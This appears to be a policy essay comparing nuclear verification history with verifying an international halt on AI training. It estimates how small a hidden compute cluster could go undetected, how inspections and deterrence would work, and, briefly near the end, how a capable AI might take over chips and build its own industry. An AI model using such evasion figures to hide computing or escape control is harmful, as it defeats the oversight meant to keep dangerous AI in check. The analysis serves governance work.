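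Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggests searching for the chemical plants that turn uranium into gas, since these may leak more than the centrifuges they supply. A decade later, according to MIT News' *Explained*, he proposed scattering cheap solar-powered sensors around a country to pick up the dust that forms when the gas escapes. But Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, notes that nobody had yet deployed a robust system, and expects simple countermeasures to force inspectors to rely on other methods in the long run. He prefers to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

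### What the critics can point to

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he considers the spread of centrifuges a success for those trying to stop nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco and later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because all his customers needed the same parts, investigators who understood one programme could recognise the others. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship after tracking its cargo from the factory.

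Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than it seems, because Montgomery's evidence concerns states that bought designs and parts abroad, while Kemp's warning concerns states that make simple machines themselves. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the imported design took Pakistan six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler home-grown ones. A state that built its own simple machines would therefore save time and avoid the orders that exposed Khan's customers.

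According to the National Academies, as of 2005 American intelligence had learned of every known nuclear weapons programme relatively early, well before the state had a bomb. That record leaves out any programmes nobody discovered. Later evidence also weakens the claim. Decision Sciences, a company that sells detection equipment, recounts that a large North Korean centrifuge plant stayed hidden until the North Korean government showed it to a Stanford professor in 2010. Still, a secret programme that succeeded would usually end in a test or an announcement, so outsiders have probably not missed many.

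Montgomery says heat probably revealed Kangson, another covert North Korean enrichment site. If so, some centrifuge plants are large enough for thermal cameras to detect, despite the figures in Physics Today, though that would not help find one the size of a cafeteria.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran received its first centrifuge designs and components in 1987. In 2001 it began building two plants at Natanz, a small pilot plant and a main plant with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. Hints of a secret enrichment programme had appeared in public by 1995, but no one publicly named the site until an Iranian opposition group did in August 2002. Commercial satellite pictures published that December showed the construction. By then the programme had been running for 15 years, but building at Natanz had begun only about a year earlier. Iran later suspended the work for a time, and ran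 its first full cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges, in April 2006.

Fordow was much smaller. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges there, which would draw roughly 90 kW, about as much as 70 H100s, at the 30 watts per machine that the National Academies' figures imply. Iran's older design would draw somewhat more. The American, French and British leaders revealed the plant in September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA about it, and American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. Judging by the satellite images described earlier, work on the plant began between June 2006 and June 2007, so the public learned of it two to three years later.

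Heat and electricity use do not seem to have exposed either plant. Informants or intelligence services pointed to the sites, and pictures of the digging helped to confirm what was there. A nuclear programme has many potential informants and a lot of digging to photograph. South Africa's employed about 1,000 people in total to make six bombs, and the National Academies think that even an experienced state would need several hundred to do it covertly. The 0.4 MW AI site described earlier might need 50 people.

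Attempts to hide a site can also make it easier to recognise. In 2021 researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 missile silos. They found the fields by looking for the inflatable domes that China had put over the silos, partly to hide them from satellites (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). An operator that used the same disguise at many AI training sites could be found this way, but one with a single building could not.

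### How small a nuclear test can instruments hear?

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Seismologists express the strength of the signal as a magnitude, on a scale where each whole unit means ten times the ground motion. For tests in hard rock, a standard formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

where a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. A one-kiloton test registers about 4.45, and a 150-kiloton test about 6.1. Below some magnitude, the signal disappears into the constant background of wind, waves and traffic. Where that point lies depends mainly on how many stations there are, how quiet they are and how close.

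When inspectors detect a tremor, they still have to work out whether an explosion caused it, because thousands of earthquakes of a similar size happen every year. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. The difference is clear only when the signal is strong. Lowering the detection threshold by one unit of magnitude lets inspectors look for explosions about 20 times smaller, but it also gives them roughly ten times as many earthquakes to rule out. Searches for data centres run into the same problem when they move from 10 MW sites to smaller ones.

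In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that 160 to 170 land stations, plus about ten ships, could identify most explosions above 5 kilotons. American tests that autumn gave weaker signals than expected, and American scientists raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons. In 1960 President Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which was thought to correspond to roughly that yield. Moscow would accept this limit if both sides also promised to stop smaller tests temporarily, with no means of checking.

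By then there was another reason to doubt the threshold. The physicist Albert Latter had calculated in 1959 that a state could muffle a test by setting it off inside a large cavity. An explosion in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves, but in a big enough cavity the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back. American scientists tested the idea in a salt dome in Mississippi. They made a cavity with a 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 and set off 0.38 kilotons inside it two years later. The signal was about 70 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt.

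A 70-fold reduction in the seismic signal lowers the magnitude by 1.85, so a one-kiloton test would register about 2.6 instead of 4.45. But the cavity has to be about 50 metres across, which means removing some 140,000 tonnes of salt, five times as much material as an operator would have to dig out for a 10 MW underground data centre. The excavation grows in proportion to the yield, so specialists generally doubt that anyone could confidently hide a muffled test of more than one or two kilotons.

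### Three inspections or seven

Because instruments could not identify the cause of every tremor, Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious ones. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering three visits a year and Washington was asking for seven, according to Daley's (2026) essay *Proving the Negative*, published on the defence website War on the Rocks. Daley stresses that the numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. Moscow also feared that inspectors would spy.

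To see how much the difference mattered, suppose that monitoring left 50 tremors a year unexplained and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, seven visits would find at least one test 81% of the time, and three visits 50% of the time. If only one of the 50 were a test, the chances would be 14% and 6%. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors. But a small quota would still work much better against a long series of tests than against a single one, which matters for AI because a state might need only one forbidden training run.

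The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

### The 150-kiloton limit and the networks that followed

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons. Instruments could easily detect a test of that size, since it causes a magnitude 6.1 tremor, which registers around the world. It was harder to measure the yield precisely enough to tell whether a test had broken the limit.

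The trouble came from geology, because the rock in Nevada, where the United States tested its bombs, weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the main Soviet site. Applying a standard Nevada formula, magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), to a 150-kiloton Soviet test would give a yield of about 470 kilotons. American analysts corrected for part of the difference but argued for years over how much to correct, while the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, and the treaty came into force in 1990 with rights to on-site measurement.

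In 1996 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty set the limit on the yield of nuclear tests at zero. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, can detect ordinary explosions well below one kiloton in many regions. Stations on several continents recorded North Korea's 2006 test, which had a yield of under a kiloton. The network is running, although the treaty has not entered into force.

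Even this network cannot detect the smallest tests, especially if a state muffles them, so it cannot fully verify a limit of zero. Supporters of the treaty accepted this gap mainly because they thought tests small enough to hide would give a state little military advantage.

### A limit set by danger

An AI agreement could also set its compute limit at the level where detection becomes reliable. If satellites find data centres reliably only above about 10 MW, negotiators could ban training runs above about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what a facility of that size could perform in 90 days. MIRI's ceiling is 24 times lower because MIRI considers models between the two limits too dangerous to allow. Governments could copy the 1960 proposal by having inspectors enforce the higher limit and relying on a promise for everything below it. But runs that escaped detection would not stay harmless for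 long, because better algorithms would let the same facility train a more capable model each year.

The nuclear example closest to a halt is probably the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to have even one bomb, although inspectors may be unable to find a plant that makes one a year. The treaty has held better than Kemp's analysis of detection might suggest, and only a few states have acquired the bomb since 1970. Kemp's explanation is that most countries able to build a weapon have been satisfied with the ability, because they value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. A halt could work similarly if most governments came to fear superintelligence more than falling behind.

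The comparison is less encouraging on the speed of change. One change of method cut the electricity needed for enrichment fiftyfold, but enrichers took decades to adopt it fully. The power needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls fiftyfold in about two and a half years at the present rates used earlier, and in a little over eight years at the slower rate Rahman assumes during a halt. Seismologists also had the advantage that bombs did not become quieter each year as detection instruments improved.

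### What computing lacks, and what helps inspectors

Computing leaves no physical trace as distinctive as those of nuclear work. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, and similar samples from North Korea contained plutonium. Inspectors can measure such particles to learn what a plant did before they arrived. If an operator removed its chips before an inspection, the inspectors might find only an empty room with a large power supply. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run sends out no wave that stations in other countries can record, apart from the possible disturbance to a shared power grid discussed earlier.

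Large-scale computing, however, gives off much more heat per square metre than centrifuge enrichment. A 10 MW data centre in a 2,000-square-metre building uses 5,000 watts per square metre, about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant and half as much as a diffusion plant. The National Academies think infrared satellites could detect a reactor that gives off about 250 MW and makes ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year. A facility able to train a 10^27 FLOP model in 90 days would draw 420 MW. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) used sharper thermal images to confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. But a 0.4 MW AI cluster is about as hard to pick out as a centrifuge plant.

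The largest advantage AI inspectors have over nuclear inspectors is the narrow supply chain for chips. Kemp argues against export controls because nearly any state can make a basic centrifuge from uncontrolled materials, but no state could make an advanced AI chip that way. Kemp's idea of looking for the plants that feed the centrifuges, rather than the centrifuges themselves, would work much better for chip factories, though not for chips already sold.

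Inspectors had trouble accounting for existing nuclear material too. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs, it gave the IAEA its records and let inspectors go anywhere relevant and interview former staff. They could still account for the uranium only to within about 5%, or just under 25 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. A 5% error in the count of AI chips at the end of 2025 would be about a million H100-equivalents. Chips ought to be easier to count than uranium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and don't end up in waste barrels. But South Africa was an easier case in other ways, because its programme was small and it wanted to prove that the programme was finished.

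*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies the nuclear record mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. The comparison is most helpful at that scale, but a training run at MIRI's compute ceiling needs a few hundred chips.

### Daley and Panda on the limits of the comparison

Daley thinks AI negotiators can learn about method from arms control, but not about strategy. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equal and vulnerable to each other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept limits or even to warn others of its progress. Daley therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China keep developing AI but declare large training runs and let a joint body check them.

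Even under this bargain, access that reassures one side can reveal the other's weaknesses, a problem Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Limiting access protects those secrets but leaves doubts, which opponents at home can use to demand more inspections. Daley expects AI to make this cycle worse, because better analysis would help inspectors both catch cheating and infer things they were not supposed to learn.

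Lower compute limits would probably make the problem worse, because inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary buildings. Each extra visit would give a state another reason to suspect spying, and the chance of finding anything at any one site would fall.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, and James McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often mix. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays civilian, while rival states check each other's weapons through methods that range from highly intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring. A halt would need something like the IAEA to watch declared chips, and the rivals would also have to search each other's territory for undeclared ones, which is much harder to negotiate.

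Panda and McKeon say that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. The history of test bans supports this only in part. Governments turned a technical doubt about small tremors into a dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, but better instruments would have left less to dispute. Panda and McKeon also want technical work to start before the politics look promising. The 1988 experiments are a good argument for that, since they came 14 years after the treaty they were meant to help verify.

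They also value verification because it reduces the uncertainty about rivals that encourages governments to plan for the worst case. The reassurance a halt could offer would depend on its compute limit, since a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of compliance under a limit of 10^24 FLOP than under one of 10^27.

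## How certain must detection be for a halt to hold?

No single method described so far would reliably find a few hundred hidden chips, but inspectors would combine several. Weak clues can add up to strong evidence, unless one act of concealment defeats them all. How strong that evidence must be depends on what a cheating government expects to gain, and to lose if caught.

### How separate clues combine

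Suppose several methods each have some chance of finding a facility, and the success of one has no bearing on the success of another. The facility escapes only if every method misses it, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the chance that one method succeeds. Take invented figures of 30% for satellites, 30% for electricity records, 40% for chip sales records and 30% for informants. The chance that all four fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 21%, which leaves a 79% chance of detection. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

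The formula generously counts any single clue as a detection. If each of the four methods also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, about 3,900 in every 100,000 will be flagged by at least one method. If inspectors acted only when two or more methods flagged the same building, false alarms would fall to about 60, but the chance of flagging the real facility would also fall, from 79% to 39%.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A government that hides a facility may also control the electricity records, the airspace and the police who would receive a tip. In the worst case, any facility that escapes the sales records also escapes the other three methods, and the chance of detection is 40%, the figure for the sales records alone. If this worst case applies half the time and the methods are independent the other half, the chance is about 60%.

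A weak method that is independent of the existing ones can therefore add more than a stronger method that repeats what inspectors already know. An independent method with a 10% chance of success would raise that 40% chance of detection to 46%, while a second thermal camera that detects only the sites the first one does would leave it unchanged. Sales records held by foreign suppliers are probably the most useful addition, because the government hiding the facility cannot edit them.

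### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six "largely independent" verification layers. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself if states implement it fully.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; states may have to replace insecure chips |
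| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work | Needs new sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
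| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Hard for other states to check |

The layers have to check whether declared chips are doing what their owners claim and whether anyone has undeclared ones. Taps, sensors and security features are much better suited to the first task. They might help with the second if a registered chip stopped reporting, but they can do little about chips that an owner hid before anyone fitted the equipment. To find those, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

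Whistleblowers, interviewers and spies get their information largely from the same people, so a loyal staff could defeat most of their work at once. Hacking and intercepted messages depend less on staff cooperation. Six fully independent layers would each need a 39% chance of success to reach a 95% chance of detection. If the three layers that rely on people worked as a single layer, and the hardware layers contributed nothing, that layer alone would need a 95% chance of success.

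Baker and colleagues don't claim that states could rely on all six today. They expect determined states to get around the hardware layers until research and testing have gone much further, and they treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, is more optimistic. It makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment. It singles out rules on AI development in data centres, which are the easier part to verify if inspectors know where the data centres are.

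### The sizes that can still hide

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest overall estimate by size. They estimate that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, and much harder to detect below that. If operators do try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Under the same assumptions as the earlier tables, a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete a run at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 about every three days. Current methods might therefore support the higher limit, since a violator would have to hide a very large site for most of a year, but could not support the lower one without extensive help from informants and chip records.

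The 10,000 figure comes from Clymer's classifier, and a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better by combining classified sensors with spies. Fordow offers some support for this, because American officials said they had watched it for years, although its planned power use was far below what satellites can detect in public tests.

The analysis has other gaps that may make detection look easier than it is. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and commercial obstacles and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They also consider only specialised AI chips, leaving open whether consumer graphics processors could be used to break an agreement.

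Tracking new chips helps inspectors because they would have to search the existing stock only once and could spend years on the same list of missing chips. But each time the parties lowered the limit, some clusters that had been under it would become violations, and inspectors would have to repeat part of the search.

### Visiting a suspected site

Suspicion of a covert facility is useful only if someone can check it. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, the exceptions being Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*. Koopmanschap and Barten list these inspections as checks on monitored facilities rather than as ways to find hidden ones, presumably because inspectors must first know where to go.

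Arms control offers a good precedent for short-notice inspections but a weaker one for access to undeclared sites. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but they went to bases and other sites that the parties had declared. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

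The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, yet no government appears to have done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the perimeter, although they may watch vehicles leaving in the meantime. An AI agreement would need much faster access because two racks of chips, unlike a chemical plant, might be gone by then.

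In the earlier satellite example, one test left about 1,000 false leads, and a second, independent test reduced them to ten. With New START's quota of 18 visits a year, inspectors choosing at random from the longer list would have less than a 2% chance of finding the facility in a year. With the shorter list, they could visit every building within a year and would have an 81% chance of finding it. In the first 90 days, however, they could make only about four visits, which would give them about a 29% chance.

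Raising the quota to 100 visits a year would let inspectors finish the shorter list within 90 days, but would barely help with the longer one. A run split across many small sites would use up visits even faster. Inspecting Rahman's 34-site network would take nearly two years at 18 visits a year, which rules out the simultaneous visits Rahman recommends.

Once inside a small site, an inspector could count the chips, check their serial numbers against the registry and look at the power supply. Under MIRI's draft, unregistered chips would themselves be a violation, so the inspector would not have to show that anyone had trained a model. This is a strong practical argument for a hardware rule, because a forbidden run is harder to prove. The operator can delete the run's records and could also remove the model's weights, which for a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes and would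 fit on a portable drive.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand could make it extremely difficult to conduct unapproved training runs unnoticed. That is believable for a company with inspectors permanently in the building, but less so for a challenge inspection, where the team would have a few days in an unfamiliar place whose owner knew they were coming.

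A state might also refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, or define refusal itself as a procedural violation. That would deter stalling, but governments have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of classified computing sites. If inspectors asked to see a larger number of ordinary buildings, they would have to interpret more of these refusals.

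### Finding the site before the run ends

IAEA nuclear inspectors aim to notice within about a month if a significant amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. The corresponding deadline for detecting covert AI training is the length of the training run.

If a search has a constant chance q of finding a facility each year, the chance of finding it within t years is 1 − (1 − q)^t. The table applies this formula to a run of 10^24 FLOP, using the 79% and 40% from the earlier example as yearly chances.

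| H100s | Time to finish 10^24 FLOP | Chance of detection first, at 79% a year | At 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 days | 12% | 4% |
| 325 | 90 days | 32% | 12% |
| 80 | One year | 79% | 40% |
| 40 | Two years | 96% | 64% |

The table gives every cluster the same yearly chance of detection, although 40 chips would be much harder to find than 1,000. It also leaves out construction, when builders and deliveries might expose the site. Despite these simplifications, a search that would probably succeed within a year would probably fail to stop a 90-day run. An operator with spare chips can finish sooner, which is one reason to keep looking for missing chips even after their number has fallen to a level that seems tolerable.

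Finding the site after a training run is much less useful, because inspectors cannot be sure of recovering every copy of the model. But one run at MIRI's ceiling would not produce superintelligence. A project with that aim would have to test ideas and train larger models for years, and a 40% chance of detection each year compounds to 92% over five years. Inspectors may therefore have time to stop a long programme even if they miss its first violation. Missing one run is tolerable if the limit is far below the dangerous level of compute, as MIRI intends, but not if better algorithms have removed that margin.

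The required certainty also depends on how many actors might cheat. Suppose ten governments or companies each run a hidden facility, and inspectors have an independent 79% chance of stopping each one in time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 90%. To bring that below 10%, inspectors would need a 99% chance of stopping each one. As the limit falls, more actors can afford a forbidden training run, so the required certainty rises while each site becomes harder to find.

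### What it takes to deter a government

Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat if fear of getting caught stops most of them from trying. Consider a government that weighs only expected gains and losses. Cheating does not pay if

p > wG ÷ (wG + L)

where p is the chance that others catch it in time, w is the chance that the project would succeed if nobody did, G is the gain from success and L is the loss from exposure. If success is certain and the gain equals the loss, p has to exceed 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, 9% is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, which is plausible if a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, as Daley fears, p has to exceed 91%.

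A hidden project's chance of success can matter as much as the penalty. If the gain is still ten times the loss but the project has only a 10% chance of working, the probability of detection, p, needs to exceed 50% instead of 91%. A halt that keeps hidden projects small and slow makes them less likely to succeed, so detection can be less certain.

The p in this formula is the would-be cheat's own estimate of the chance of detection, and governments may overestimate their ability to keep secrets. Intelligence agencies add to this problem when they conceal how much they can detect, as they usually have to. A published inspection record or a few well-explained discoveries might deter cheating more than a better secret sensor would.

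MIRI's team relies on increasing what a violator would lose if caught. Its proposed responses escalate from diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions to destroying the violator's AI infrastructure. Aaron Scher expects leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone to demand whatever access they needed and threaten force against any country that refused. He also expects them to spend billions on improving verification, so he sees politics as a greater obstacle than technology.

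Fear alone may not remove the temptation to cheat, though. In a simple model with two rivals, each gains power from having a slightly more capable AI than the other. If both become more afraid, they agree on a lower limit, but each still has a reason to exceed it. Scher's argument also depends on a believable threat of force. The threat would probably be believable against a small state, but an attack on Chinese or American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

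Others would rely mainly on deterrence between rivals, with or without a halt. The best-known version of this view, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, holds that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Supporters say the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to damage.

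The same threat is much weaker against a small hidden site, because rivals cannot sabotage a cluster unless they know where it is. They could still punish the state with sanctions or an attack on its declared data centres, but they would need convincing evidence that the cluster existed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. Such monitoring would serve a halt and a policy of mutual deterrence equally well.

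### Would the leakage matter?

Scher expects a halt to miss some chips and some forbidden research, but thinks these would probably be too little to support a serious attempt at superintelligence. Scher's reasons are that new chips would be tracked, missing ones would gradually fail, and efficiency research would be banned. MIRI also proposes a list of approved training techniques for declared runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would then notice the unfamiliar code if a covert project tested a new algorithm at scale on monitored chips.

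This is a stronger argument against a multi-year programme than against a single violation. With 10,000 missing chips, the low end of Scher's range, a cheater could still exceed MIRI's ceiling many times a year. The approved-techniques rule also does nothing to stop experiments on the hidden chips.

The most developed model of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence by ten years in which the United States and China would slow AI development together instead of halting it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's computing power (80% interval) if it began a year before the agreement and the United States enforced the rules competently.

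In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million, about half of them used for AI research, so open projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research. The AI Futures Project thinks computing power drives most progress, so it expects the covert project to fall far behind. It puts the chance that such a project would both stay undetected and move fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting.

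Half a million chips is a reasonable assumption, since it matches the top of Scher's range and falls within Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled to China. The conclusion that cheating would not be worthwhile is more doubtful. One reader objected that China could benefit even from a failed covert project, because the agreement would slow American progress in the meantime.

Openness is another difficulty because a covert project could read whatever companies publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. To limit this risk, the group proposes restricting algorithmic progress and letting the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, because ideas leak more easily than chips.

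That answer is not available under a strict halt, because the open projects would stop advancing. But a halt would also leave fewer chips and robots for a much more capable AI to take over if a secret project built one. Unless the AI could act through very unusual means, it would have to build up its own computing power and industry, which other governments would have a better chance of detecting.

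Koopmanschap and Barten worry mainly that failing to find hidden facilities would weaken the rest of the agreement, because inspectors would monitor only the computing power that owners choose to show them. Since progress on detection may be harder than progress on tracking chips or monitoring known sites, they suggest studying how to slow the fall of the threshold instead, for example by restricting research. MIRI's proposal for slowing that fall is similar.

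Better detection might stop helping at some point. In the debate over the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter considered the possibility of an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on very little hardware. If the American and Chinese governments both had it, each could run it in secret. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared the technology enough to refuse it, even knowing that the other could use it unnoticed. That is a much higher standard than accepting limits that inspectors can check.

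### Building a covert project on purpose

During a long halt, governments would also grow less certain about what a hidden project could achieve. They might know roughly how many chips were missing but not how capable a model those chips could train, because nobody would be developing models openly. Scher discusses a remedy in which an international authority runs its own closely supervised project, using only as many chips as it thinks a cheater might have.

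Scher is undecided about whether to allow supervised work on the kind of AI that a halt prohibits. Such work could resemble the tests in which companies hire people to break into their own computer systems, or it could lead careful governments to build what they were trying to prevent. Scher argues that if supervision made this work safe, the world could allow supervised development and would not need a halt. But without the work, the authority would understand less each year of what it was up against, and it would still have to set limits and judge suspicions.

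The danger of the supervised project would depend largely on its size. A replica of a 500,000-chip covert effort would be larger than any run the proposed ceilings allow, and if its methods leaked, they would help the cheats it was meant to study. A project that stopped well short of the estimated danger level could still measure how quickly algorithms were improving, which is the number inspectors most need to work out how small a facility to look for.
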